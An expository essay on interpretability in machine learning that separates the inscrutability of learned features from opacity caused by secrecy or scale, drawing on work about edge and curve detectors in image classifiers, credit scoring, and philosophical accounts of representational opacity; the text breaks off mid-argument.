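# Inscrutability in machine learning and how it differs from opacity

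## What a feature is, and the ways a model can be hard to understand

In machine learning, a training program fits a mathematical model to examples, so that no programmer has to write out the rules. Banks train such models on past loans to estimate who will repay, and hospitals train them on labelled scans to find tumours. People often cannot say why a model gave a particular output, and they then call it a black box, opaque or inscrutable, usually without distinguishing the terms. These terms cover at least two problems. A model is opaque when the people concerned cannot see or follow how it works. It is inscrutable, in the sense used here, when the features it relies on have no ready meaning for people, which can be true even if its owner has published every number in it.

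### Features and ready meaning

A *feature* is a quantity computed from the input that a model uses to produce its output. The number of links in an e-mail is a feature in many spam filters.

A *hand-crafted feature* is one that people chose and defined before training. One example is the share of a credit limit in use. Someone at the lender decided to divide the card balance by the limit and give the model the result. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry, where clinicians help engineers choose quantities such as cortical thickness (the thickness of the brain's outer layer), which the engineers then calculate from each scan.

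A *learned feature* is one whose definition training has set. One way to get such features from images is convolution, which Ratti also describes. A small grid of numbers, the kernel, slides across the picture. At each stop the program multiplies every pixel under the grid by the number lying over it and adds up the products:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are pixel values and the w's are the kernel's numbers. Training starts with arbitrary w's and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on the examples. Later layers repeat the operation on the sums, with a nonlinear step in between, and the result is an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the picture. The arithmetic at each step is hardly more difficult than dividing a balance by a limit, but training produced the definition without anyone having a meaning in mind for it.

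A feature has *ready meaning* when people in the field can say, without further research, what fact about the case it records. Any loan officer knows that a value of 0.9 for the credit feature means the customer has drawn nine tenths of her limit. Ratti points out that embeddings may represent magnitudes that have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. An article in Communications of the ACM describes an image classifier that recognises dogs very well although its nodes do not obviously correspond to a wet nose, ears or fur. Some learned features, such as edge detectors, are recognisable, so being learned does not make a feature meaningless. Fractional anisotropy, another of Ratti's hand-made brain features, measures how strongly water in tissue diffuses along one direction. It has ready meaning because specialists in brain imaging can read it, even though most patients cannot.

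Features that people make by hand can also be hard to understand. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that gives reports of possible child abuse a risk score from 1 to 20. The model is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds, over more than 400 handmade features worded in ordinary language. When the team showed screeners how much each feature had contributed to a score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves. One read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, about food aid to the family, were clearly worded, but the screeners could not see what food aid had to do with abuse. This separate problem is called nonintuitiveness, which means that people can state and understand a rule but cannot see why it should hold.

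Zytek and colleagues draw on five of their own projects, mostly with tabular data, and say that images need a separate discussion. In their survey of the literature, 106 papers mentioned interpretable features, 49 of those claimed to produce them, and only 18 of the 49 offered any concrete definition of one. The general lesson that a model is only as interpretable as its features has since appeared in medical research. *xMICD* (2026), which proposes a way of representing patients' diagnosis codes, repeats that even a linear regression is hard to interpret if its inputs lack clear meaning.

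### Burrell's three sources of opacity

Much of the later writing on opacity starts from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which covers spam filters, card-fraud detection, credit scoring and other systems that classify and rank. Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state conceals how its system works. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people lack the specialist skill of reading and writing code. The third arises from the way learning algorithms operate at the scale of real applications. Burrell describes it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". "High dimensions" means that the model handles each case as a list of thousands or millions of numbers at once, whereas a person can keep only a handful in mind.

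The wording of this third form suggests that it already includes the problem of missing meaning, since semantic interpretation is interpretation in terms of meaning. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a discussion of AI in medicine, reads Burrell in roughly this way. It renames the third form "cognitive mismatch" and applies it to cases where nobody can put a system's reasoning into terms humans can understand.

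But a model's scale and the meaning of its features are separate problems, as two invented lenders show. One adds up 50,000 features, each a plainly worded fact about the applicant's accounts. No one could survey the whole sum, yet an auditor who picked out any single term would know what it meant. The other lender adds up three numbers from an embedding of the applicant's transaction history. The applicant could check that sum by hand, but nobody, including the lender, could say what any of the three numbers represented. In most real systems, a large network would have produced those numbers, so the problem of scale would still exist at an earlier step. Even so, someone could have a complete list of the multiplications behind a number and still not know what fact it represents. Burrell's third form therefore includes both scale and missing meaning, and knowing that a model belongs to this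 category isn't enough to determine which problem it has.

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, distinguish lack of access from lack of meaning. *Access opacity* is limited access to the parts of a system that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling it, where having access to a part means knowing where it is and what role it plays. They trace it to the designers' disclosure policies, the skills of the person examining the system, and the system's complexity, and they relate these three factors to Burrell's three forms of opacity. *Semantic opacity* occurs when the format in which a system stores and handles information keeps people from giving that information a meaning. They add *link opacity*, where a scientific model conveys too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws of the thing it models. On their account, none of the three is a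 necessary or sufficient condition for another, but one can lead to another in practice, as when poor access to a model stops people from working out what its parts mean.

Semantic opacity is broader than missing meaning as defined above, because it also covers cases where a good interpretation exists but a particular person lacks the background to grasp it. Facchini and Termine assert, without testing it, that the numbers inside a deep network have only an instrumental meaning, as the values that keep prediction error low. That is an empirical claim, which a definition cannot settle.

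### The word "inscrutable"

Authors use "inscrutable" in several senses, so readers can easily mistake a disagreement about the word for one about machines. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who write on law and machine learning, use it to mean complexity. A post on Crooked Timber (2026) uses it in roughly the same way, equating the inscrutability of AI with the black-box problem and referring to networks that are very complex matrices of numbers. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) responds to the charge that mysterious, unaccountable software makes the logic of critical decisions inscrutable, and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. Kroll could be entirely right about how software works and who should answer for it, and some models could still have features that nobody can name.

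Conversely, some authors describe the same phenomenon under another name. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose views Ratti examines, called it representational opacity, and with Alvarado he described representations whose features "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts". Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, classify it as opacity "in principle", along with that of systems that rewrite their own programs while running. One of their reasons for calling a system opaque in principle is that people cannot fully identify what a network's layers mean. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity, which concerns informational content.

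From here on, "inscrutable" means only that the features a model relies on lack a readily understood meaning, however much its owner discloses. We stipulate this definition to distinguish the problem from nondisclosure.

### Felten's four complaints

The meaning of "explainable" varies just as much. In *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ed Felten sorted the complaint that an algorithm offers no explanation into four kinds.

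- *Confidentiality.* Somebody knows how the decision came about and withholds it, perhaps as a trade secret. Felten regards this as a legal and institutional problem and finds no fault in the algorithm.
- *Complexity.* Everything about the algorithm is known, but it is too complicated to understand. Felten thinks this complaint has limits, since one can always rerun the algorithm with the person a year older or $1,000 a year richer and see what changes.
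- *Unreasonableness.* The workings are clear and the statistics sound, but the result makes no sense to people. Felten imagines a credit model that uses the colour of applicants' socks, because careful studies have shown that sock colour correlates with default even after controlling for other factors. What resists explanation in this case, Felten says, is the world.
- *Injustice.* People understand the workings and think them wrong. They want a justification, and a description of the mechanism does not supply one.

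The list does not include missing meaning, and sock colour has a ready meaning. An applicant can object that socks have nothing to do with debt only because she knows that the feature is about socks. If the model had instead used the 212th number of an embedding, and that number happened to track socks, neither she nor the bank could have found it absurd or unfair. The third and fourth complaints therefore assume that somebody can say what the features record. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, came close to this point in a comment under the post. He wrote that explanation should bring out the regularities that training has found, so that people can judge whether they reflect a cause or a potentially spurious correlation.

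Felten's what-if test still works on an inscrutable model, because a bank can rerun the model with a higher income and report the new result. Another commenter doubted how useful this is, since with some models an applicant who knows the results for an extra $500 and an extra $1,000 still knows nothing about the result for an extra $501.

### Disclosure and meaning

If disclosure and meaning are separate matters, all four combinations of them should be possible, and they are.

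| | Features with ready meaning | Features without ready meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Undisclosed** | A lender's secret scorecard (a table of points for named facts): opaque, not inscrutable | A company's proprietary image classifier: opaque and inscrutable |
| **Disclosed** | A published scorecard: neither, for anyone who can add | An image classifier with open weights: inscrutable, with no secrecy left to remove |

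The rows track only secrecy, the first of Burrell's sources of opacity. A classifier with open weights is still opaque to people who cannot read code, and one with millions of weights is too large for even an expert to survey. The columns are also a simplification, since one model can mix features of both kinds.

A recent example of movement down the left-hand column comes from Germany. Fiedler (2026) reported in March, in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, that SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, now publishes a score from 100 to 999 that consumers can calculate themselves by adding up points for twelve criteria. A person with no payment disruptions gets 264 points for that criterion, according to PwC Legal. This is not purely a case of disclosure, because SCHUFA also changed the formula; the earlier method used about 250 data points by PwC Legal's count. The older scores also remain in use. SCHUFA's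 *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* puts take-up of the new score at around 25 percent of the companies that used its industry scores.

Even here, disclosure removed only the secrecy. A report on the new score by the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), quotes a consumer whose rating had dropped to "good" although the consumer could see no worsening in their finances. The consumer found the drop neither transparent nor justified. One complaint does not measure public opinion, but this one is recognisably of Felten's fourth kind, and publishing a points table does not resolve it.

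The social network X went further towards the bottom right-hand cell. It first released feed-ranking code in 2023, when it was still Twitter, but the release was partial. NYU's CSMaP, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, noted that key parameters, feature sets and model weights were absent or abstracted. The parts that were released had plain meanings. One file, taken at face value, made a like worth half a retweet. In January 2026 X published the code of a new system, and PPC Land, in *X's algorithm source code drops*, reported the engineers' statement that they had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". A transformer, a type of large neural network, now predicts from a user's history how likely they are to engage with each post. The last step is still legible, since xAI's *x-algorithm*, the documentation of the code, describes the final score as a weighted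 combination of these predictions, and anyone can understand the probability of a reply. But the transformer computes that probability through intermediate quantities learned in training, and the published code doesn't label them.

Burrell separated forms of opacity because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this point to the governance of AI. Disclosure ends secrecy. Lack of skill calls for teaching, or for an expert who examines the model on the public's behalf. Excessive size calls for a smaller model or a good summary. When the learned features have no ready meaning, researchers can try to find out what they record, or builders can restrict the model to features that people already understand. Disclosure does neither, although outside researchers can hardly start studying the learned features without the weights.

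*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is more hopeful about a single remedy. It accepts that secrecy can be hard, and sometimes undesirable, to undo, but holds that systems that explain themselves can address both technical illiteracy and the mismatch with human reasoning. This is plausible when the mismatch comes from the model's size, since an explanation can pick out the few features that mattered most in a case. It is harder when the features lack meaning to people because, as Zytek and colleagues observe, explanations use the language of the model's features. A loan officer can tell an applicant that the share of their credit limit in use lowered their score by 40 points. An explanation that names the 212th number of an embedding may be correct, but it gives the officer nothing useful to tell the applicant.

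## What the edge detectors of an image classifier show

Image classifiers make it easiest to check whether a learned feature means anything to people, because a researcher can look at the pictures that give the feature a high value. Their simplest features are edge detectors, which give a high value where brightness changes sharply from one side to the other, and anyone can verify one with pencil and paper.

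### The arithmetic of one detector

A greyscale picture is a grid of brightness values, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Here is one convolution kernel next to a patch of nine pixels:

```
kernel              patch
-1   0   1          10   10   200
-2   0   2          10   10   200
-1   0   1          10   10   200
```

The patch is dark on the left and in the middle and bright on the right, so it contains a vertical edge. Row by row, the weighted sum is:

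- top row: (−1)(10) + (0)(10) + (1)(200) = 190
- middle row: (−2)(10) + (0)(10) + (2)(200) = 380
- bottom row: (−1)(10) + (0)(10) + (1)(200) = 190

The total is 760. A uniform patch gives 0 at any brightness, because the weights on the left cancel those on the right. A horizontal edge also gives 0, since each row is uniform. Mirroring the original patch, so that every row is (200, 10, 10), gives −760. Networks of this kind usually pass the total through a rectifier, relu(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves 760 unchanged and turns −760 into 0. The detector therefore responds only to edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right.

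If the kernel moves one pixel at a time, it has 98 × 98 = 9,604 positions in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. The totals form a *feature map*, a new grid that shows where the vertical edges are.

A kernel with every sign reversed would detect the edges that the rectifier discarded. If s is the first kernel's total, the two rectified results add up to max(s, 0) + max(−s, 0) = |s|, which is 760 for both the original patch and its mirror image. Trained networks contain something close to this arrangement. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, studied an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. They found that its first-layer edge filters almost always come in pairs of opposite sign, and that units in the next layer combine them to respond to an edge whichever side is darker.

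Even for a kernel with nine known weights, "vertical edge" is only an approximate name. An edge with half the contrast, whose rows are (10, 10, 105), gives 380. So does a patch that is dark everywhere except for one pixel of brightness 200 halfway down the right-hand side. Nobody can tell the two apart from the number 380 alone. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, makes the same point about detectors for dog faces and floppy ears, arguing that such descriptions necessarily fail to capture what the detectors do, since the detectors are defined by numerical parameters. The edge kernel still has a ready meaning, because the mismatch is small enough to work out in a minute and people in the field call it an edge detector without misleading one another.

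### Edge filters that nobody designed

Training can arrive at filters much like this one from a random start. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Their program tried to rebuild each patch I as a weighted sum of 192 small template images φᵢ, with weights aᵢ, and adjusted both to make this cost as low as possible:

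E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The left-hand term, which sums over the pixels, is the error in the rebuilt patch. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows when many templates contribute to the patch, so it favours a *sparse* code, in which a few templates contribute most of it. The constant λ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy, and σ is a scaling constant. The formula has no term for edges or objects. After about 400,000 patch presentations, most of the templates had become short light-and-dark stripes, each at its own position, angle and scale. They resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to.

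A control experiment is evidence that the edge-like templates come from the photographs, which are full of outlines and boundaries, and not from the method itself. When Olshausen and Field gave the program artificial images of isolated bright pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they gave it images of long regular gratings, it learned gratings.

Although a classifier has the different goal of predicting labels, its first layer learns much the same features. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which did much to establish this approach to vision. The network has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters, and it learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its first-layer filters became detectors for edges and for particular colours at edges. Olah's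 team later reported that colour-contrast filters and Gabor filters make up most of the first layer in every vision model they had looked at. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its borders and responds to edges at one angle.

The first layer is easy to inspect because its weights apply directly to pixels, so a researcher can print them as small pictures. Deeper layers apply their weights to the results of earlier layers, so printing those weights does not produce a recognizable picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, addressed this by running a network backwards. They picked one high value in a feature map, set all the other values in that layer to zero, and undid the network's operations one at a time until they reached pixels. One of these operations, max pooling, keeps only the largest number in each small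 block, so they recorded where each largest number had come from and put it back there. The result is a faint fragment of the original photograph, containing the structure that produced the high value.

In Zeiler and Fergus's network, which closely followed AlexNet, layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 had feature maps for dog faces and for birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying positions. When Zeiler and Fergus applied the reconstructions to AlexNet, they saw that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. They shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them in smaller steps, and classification improved.

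### How far the names can be trusted

People can misidentify what such pictures show. The 2018 survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* calls subjective interpretation a major limitation of visualisation, because the people who proposed a method typically interpret its results by eye. Zeiler and Fergus ran one test that did not depend on visual inspection. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the values in a layer changed. In layer 5, the changes were more consistent for eyes and noses than for randomly chosen regions (scores between 0.067 and 0.079, against 0.107, where lower means more consistent). By layer 7, the difference had almost disappeared. Five photographs are very few, but the result fits the view that the middle of the network represents parts of the face.

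The most thorough test of whether a unit's name fits is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studied ten units in mixed3b, a layer of InceptionV1. Each unit seemed to respond to curved lines at a different angle, although the network had been trained to sort photographs into categories, not to find curves. Many of the images that gave one unit, 3b:379, its highest values showed clocks, so a hasty observer could have called it a clock detector. Neuroscientists are familiar with this problem. Poldrack notes that a natural scene on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex, which by itself would be consistent with that area detecting scenes, screens or edges.

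To decide between curves and clocks, the researchers checked which parts of each image had raised the unit's value. They also drew artificial curves, varying the angle, the tightness of the bend and the colour. Some plain drawings drove the units as much as 24 standard deviations above their average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's values, according to whether they contained a curve at the right angle. His labels matched the strong responses well, but the weak responses were less clear. Clear and imperfect curves account for 55 percent when each level of response is weighted by its contribution to the unit's average output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, and on inspection many of the images in which Cammarata had seen no curve did contain faint ones. Their explanation is reasonable, but they already believed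 the unit detected curves. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the unit's response by several standard deviations, whereas a person looking for curves would probably not react so differently.

The team expected to need a week to understand the curve units, but spent months. They say they had grasped the basics at first glance, so the months went into confirming a name the units already had.

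Researchers had no existing name for what some other units detected. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units that confused the team at first and turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Photographs often have this pattern at the outline of an object, where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background. The researchers now call these units high-low frequency detectors and regard them as simple. The feature lacked ready meaning, as defined here, when the team first met it, because they had to do research to find out what it was. It has since acquired ready meaning for people who know the work, which shows that ready meaning can change even when the network's weights do not.

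Units get harder to name in the middle layers. *An Overview of Early Vision* sorts 1,056 units from the first five layers into families. Olah's team found detectors for lines and tiny curves in the third layer, for small circles and triangles in the fourth, and for fur, eyes and crude heads in the fifth. But the fifth layer, mixed3b, also has many units that fit no simple description. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part but also respond to much else. The researchers call the families ad hoc, and they spent only a few minutes on many of the units.

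Unit 4a:406, one layer further on, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with some odd extra responses. The images that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, so *Curve Detectors* suggests that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The researchers concede that choosing between such names is a judgement call.

Some units cannot be described by a single name. *Zoom In* describes one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Visualisation suggests that these have no hidden common property, because the unit responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. To understand the weight between two units with five unrelated meanings each, a researcher has to consider 25 possible relations. Such a unit may still combine features that can each be named, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*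 (2024) reports progress in separating them in these early layers.

### Describing a feature and giving a reason

All of this evidence is about whether people can describe what a unit records, but explaining a decision takes more than that. Suppose someone asks why a classifier labelled a photograph as a dog and is told that there is a vertical edge at pixel (40, 61). She can understand this answer and check it against the image, but it gives her no reason to think that the picture shows a dog, because a door frame or a lamp post could have produced the same edge.

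Raw pixel values are an even clearer example of features that are easy to describe but don't explain how a classifier works. "Pixel (40, 61) has brightness 200" needs no interpretation, but listing the brightness of every pixel would only reproduce the image.

A description of a feature tells people what fact about the case the feature records. That fact is a reason only if people can also see how it bears on the output, so that they can weigh it and perhaps dispute it. "It has floppy ears" is a reason to classify an animal as a dog, since many dogs have floppy ears and lamp posts don't, and somebody who thinks the animal is a rabbit can point out that some rabbits have them too. In credit decisions, people can both describe the share of a credit limit in use and see how it bears on the output, which may be why the two are easy to confuse. People can describe an edge in a photograph, but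 they can't see how it bears on the classifier's output.

A single edge predicts almost nothing by itself. Its effect on the output depends on thousands of other edges, but people understand quite well why edges in general help to recognise things. In Felten's sock-colour example, by contrast, one feature predicted default by itself and nobody could see why.

An edge is a fragment of a reason, since anyone who saw all the edges drawn on a sheet of paper would see the dog. But she would be seeing a shape, such as the outline of a head, and if asked, she would mention the head and leave out the coordinates of the edges. The network may also contain parts that can be cited this way. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, reports tracing how InceptionV1 assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. An explanation that cites those parts would be a good one, and it could go on to say how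 curves and edges make up the snout. However, it would depend on units from the middle and later layers, where it is less certain what each unit should be called, so the features of image classifiers that are easiest to describe tend to be the least useful as reasons.

Whether a feature gives a reason also depends on the decision. If a factory camera inspects panes of glass for cracks, "There is an edge at (40, 61)" is a good reason to reject a pane, because sound glass has no edges in the middle. Poldrack makes a related point about formats: a map of edges is useful for finding the boundaries of objects, but the output of a cat detector is more useful for telling whether there is a cat in the picture.

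A feature that people can name can also be a bad reason for a classification. One feature map in layer 5 of Zeiler and Fergus's network responded to image patches that seemed to have little in common, but reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background. If that map raised the score for "dog" because people photograph dogs on lawns, the explanation would be clear and would expose a fault in the classifier. Ratti describes a medical case in which a network classifies scans as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information left in the image. Describing the feature in such cases doesn't justify the classification, but it is valuable because it lets people see that the justification is missing.

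A strong response from a nameable feature also does not show that the decision rested on it. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded how the output changed. The strongest feature in layer 5 responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel did the most damage to the classification. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball stayed visible, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball". They present only three such photographs, but the car alone shows that an explanation listing only the most active named features could mislead.

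It would be unfair to hold networks to a standard that people do not meet. Robin Hill, in the Communications of the ACM article on the dog classifier, points out that people may recognise things without being able to say accurately which features they used. Someone who mentions the nose, ears and fur may have gone by the gait or the tilt of the head. Hill concludes that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided, because there is no reason to expect a network to pick out the features that people favour. This is sound as a warning against assuming that the features will match, but the units for dog faces and curves show that the search sometimes succeeds. Hill's observation about people is more relevant to the reasons they give. When a person says "it has floppy ears", the answer is useful because others can check and judge it, even if it does not accurately describe how she recognised the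 dog.

### Edge features that engineers wrote

The kernel in the worked example is the Sobel filter, a hand-designed kernel that Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman proposed at Stanford in 1968. Engineers normally use it with a copy rotated 90 degrees. If the two totals at a point are g₁ and g₂, the edge strength there is √(g₁² + g₂²), and the ratio of g₂ to g₁ gives the edge's direction.

For years, engineers built recognition systems on features like this. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced one such method, histograms of oriented gradients, in 2005 to find pedestrians. It divides a window of 64 by 128 pixels into small square cells and adds up the strength of the brightness changes in each of nine directions within each cell. It then adjusts the results for local contrast in overlapping blocks of four cells, which gives 105 blocks of 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers. A simple linear classifier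 uses a weighted sum of these numbers to determine whether the window contains a person.

People chose every step of that procedure, and a vision engineer can say that each of the 3,780 numbers records how much of the brightness change in a particular small square runs in a particular direction. But one of those numbers explains why the program detected a pedestrian no better than the vertical edge at pixel (40, 61) does. Specialists can describe these hand-crafted features, but the features don't give anyone a reason for the program's output. The same is true of the features that training produced in the first layer of AlexNet.

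The curve detectors allow a closer comparison because they exist in both learned and hand-set versions. After working out how InceptionV1 builds its curve units from simpler ones, Olah's team set all the weights of a small network by hand and got units that behaved much like the learned ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) gives the full reconstruction. The copy is not exact, and the team acknowledges in *Zoom In* that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the original. But to the extent that the learned and hand-set units respond to the same curves, they record the same fact about a picture, and it would be strange to say that this fact has a meaning only when a person set the weights.

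Whether a feature came from an engineer or from training is therefore some evidence of whether it has ready meaning, but does not settle the question. An engineer writing a feature usually starts from something she can name, while training keeps any weights that reduce the error, whether or not they correspond to anything people have a word for. For example, no engineer would have written the cat-and-car unit on purpose.

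## The view that missing meaning is a problem of its own

Some philosophers of science think a person could know everything about how a network computes and still not know what its features are about. The alternative is that missing meaning is a by-product of the network's size, and a good enough map of the network would get rid of the problem. The unit that responds to cats and cars would then be just one more thing nobody has worked out yet. The philosophers' argument grew out of an older discussion of computer simulations, which was mostly about whether anyone could follow the steps.

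### Opacity in simulations

A computer simulation calculates step by step how a system such as the atmosphere develops. Scientists often use simulations because they cannot solve the equations directly (*Computer Simulations in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning those that bear on what she can know. He called it *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Opacity in this sense is always relative to somebody, and San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that it comes in degrees.

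In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke apply the definition to the software that simulates proton collisions for ATLAS, an experiment at the particle-physics laboratory CERN. A full simulation can involve about a million lines of code, and probably no one will ever review them all. But physicists wrote the code for a purpose, and each part derives from some model in physics. The quarter of a million lines specific to ATLAS come with about 70,000 lines of commentary. A physicist can therefore usually find out what any given line stands for, even though some of the parameters are merely fitted to measured data.

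Boge and Grünke test how deep this opacity goes by imagining Laplace's demon, an intellect like the human one but vastly more powerful. The demon could read a million lines as easily as a person reads ten, so the simulation is opaque only because of human limits. They say the same of neural networks. One network that physicists tried on collision data had five hidden layers, the layers between input and output, with 300 units in each. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 300⁵ routes through those layers, or about 2.4 trillion. No person could follow them all, but the demon could, and it could also recompute every adjustment of the weights during training. Boge and Grünke do see something new in training, because the program adjusts the weights without a scientist stepping in and the finished weights do not show how training arrived at them, but the missing information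 is still a record of steps.

Whether the demon would also know what the 300 units in the third layer are about depends on what counts as a relevant element. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) takes the definition to be about steps and applies it to today's language models. He describes "Humphreys opacity" as the inability to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a desirable output. On that reading, the demon lacks no relevant knowledge, but Humphreys had hinted at something more in a 2004 passage that Boge and Grünke quote. He wrote that neural networks have no explicit algorithm at the level where people could use it as an explanation, and he also mentioned "the inscrutability of the hidden units".

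### Representations that people cannot read

Humphreys later discussed this second difficulty under the name representational opacity. As Ratti reconstructs his account, a network's representations are *implicit*, because people must make an inference or a transformation to find out what they refer to, and *distributed*, because many units carry one feature and one unit helps to carry many. A small invented example shows both properties. Suppose that a lender's network has come to encode two facts about an applicant, the share of her credit limit in use (a) and the share of her income that goes on rent (b), in two units:

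u₁ = a + b

u₂ = a − b

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the units have the values 1.2 and 0.6. Both units depend on both facts. A loan officer has no word for credit use plus rent share, and u₁ would also be 1.2 for someone who uses half her limit and spends 70 percent of her income on rent. Anyone who knows how the units were computed can recover a as (u₁ + u₂)/2 and b as (u₁ − u₂)/2. In a real network, the calculation might have to cover thousands of units and many nonlinear steps, and Humphreys observes that the methods for making such inferences are often unknown.

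Scientific models, by contrast, are often *local*, meaning that most of their variables and parameters each stand for one element of the thing being modelled. The contrast is imperfect because, as Ratti notes, ordinary models also contain noise terms that refer to nothing specific and idealisations such as infinite populations.

In the lender example, a and b have names, so the task is only to decode them. In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, an essay on the economic and cultural effects of big data, Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) consider representations whose features match no familiar linguistic concept. Even if people decoded such a representation, they still could not put what they found into words. Alvarado and Humphreys therefore ask whether some representations are permanently unknowable. Humphreys takes this possibility seriously mainly because people design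 the hardware and the architecture, while the computer constructs the details of the internal representations. This is a good reason not to expect the features to match human concepts, but the edge filters in AlexNet show that a match is still possible.

Humphreys also assumes that the units refer to something. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) separates two senses of "representation". In the relational sense, one thing stands for another. In the functional sense, which the paper uses for patterns of activity in networks and brains, calling something a representation describes its role in a system. If a network's units represent only in the functional sense, they may not stand for anything that people could uncover, and any meaning they have will come from people.

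### How the network learned and what it learned

Boge takes a similar position in his own work, where he divides the opacity of deep learning in two. *How-opacity* is ignorance of how training alters the function that the network computes. Boge regards it as continuous with the opacity of simulations, since it comes from the complexity of the algorithm. *What-opacity* is ignorance of what the network learned, meaning which features of the data its success depends on. He thinks simulations have no equivalent, because scientists who write a simulation begin with a concept of what they want to simulate. Scientists who train a network begin only with a concept of the data and have to connect the result to the world afterwards.

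One of his examples is a comparison of learning methods by particle physicists, which Boge and Grünke also describe. The programs had to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from ordinary collisions that ended in the same debris. Some inputs were low-level, such as the momenta of particles, which the detector measures more or less directly. Others were high-level quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass m of a particle that has already decayed into two others:

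m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

Here E₁ and E₂ are the energies of the two decay products and p₁ and p₂ are their momenta, in units where the speed of light is 1. Mass is a hand-crafted feature that any physicist understands. Yet deep networks that received only the low-level inputs outperformed shallow networks and decision trees that received everything. Deep networks that received only the high-level quantities did worse. The networks trained on low-level data had evidently learned something at least as useful as the physicists' features, but one could not tell from the test score what it was.

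Boge argues that what-opacity is independent of how-opacity because researchers can reduce either one using variables unrelated to the other. For how-opacity, he cites a study in which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information each layer of a network held about the input and the output during training. Their data were arbitrary patterns of dots, so the study could only be about the learning process. For what-opacity, he cites the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, who did not need to know how the weights had changed during training. They reweighted simulated collision data so that a chosen quantity no longer carried any information, then measured how much worse the network did. In one scenario, removing the mass of a new particle stopped the network from detecting it. In another, the network still had some success without the mass, but did no better than chance once they also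 removed a quantity that reflects the angles at which the debris flies apart.

These studies show only that researchers can investigate the two questions separately. To defend his independence claim against someone who thinks that meaning follows from the details, Boge would have to show that what-opacity would remain even if how-opacity disappeared completely. Similarly, a surveyor can measure a field's area from the air without measuring its sides, but someone who knew the sides and angles could work out the area. Boge himself notes that it sometimes helps to reduce how-opacity first.

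The study by Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek also succeeded because the physicists already had the right candidates, mass and angle, and could remove each in turn. What-opacity of this kind ends as soon as somebody identifies the quantity. Boge worries more about a network that discovers something for which nobody has yet formed a concept, because researchers would then have no candidate to test.

### The oscillator and the exclusive-or

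To explain why a network's numbers are harder to interpret than those of other models, Boge compares two small pieces of mathematics. One is the damped harmonic oscillator, a model of anything that swings back and forth and gradually comes to rest:

d²X/dt² + γ · dX/dt + ω²X = 0

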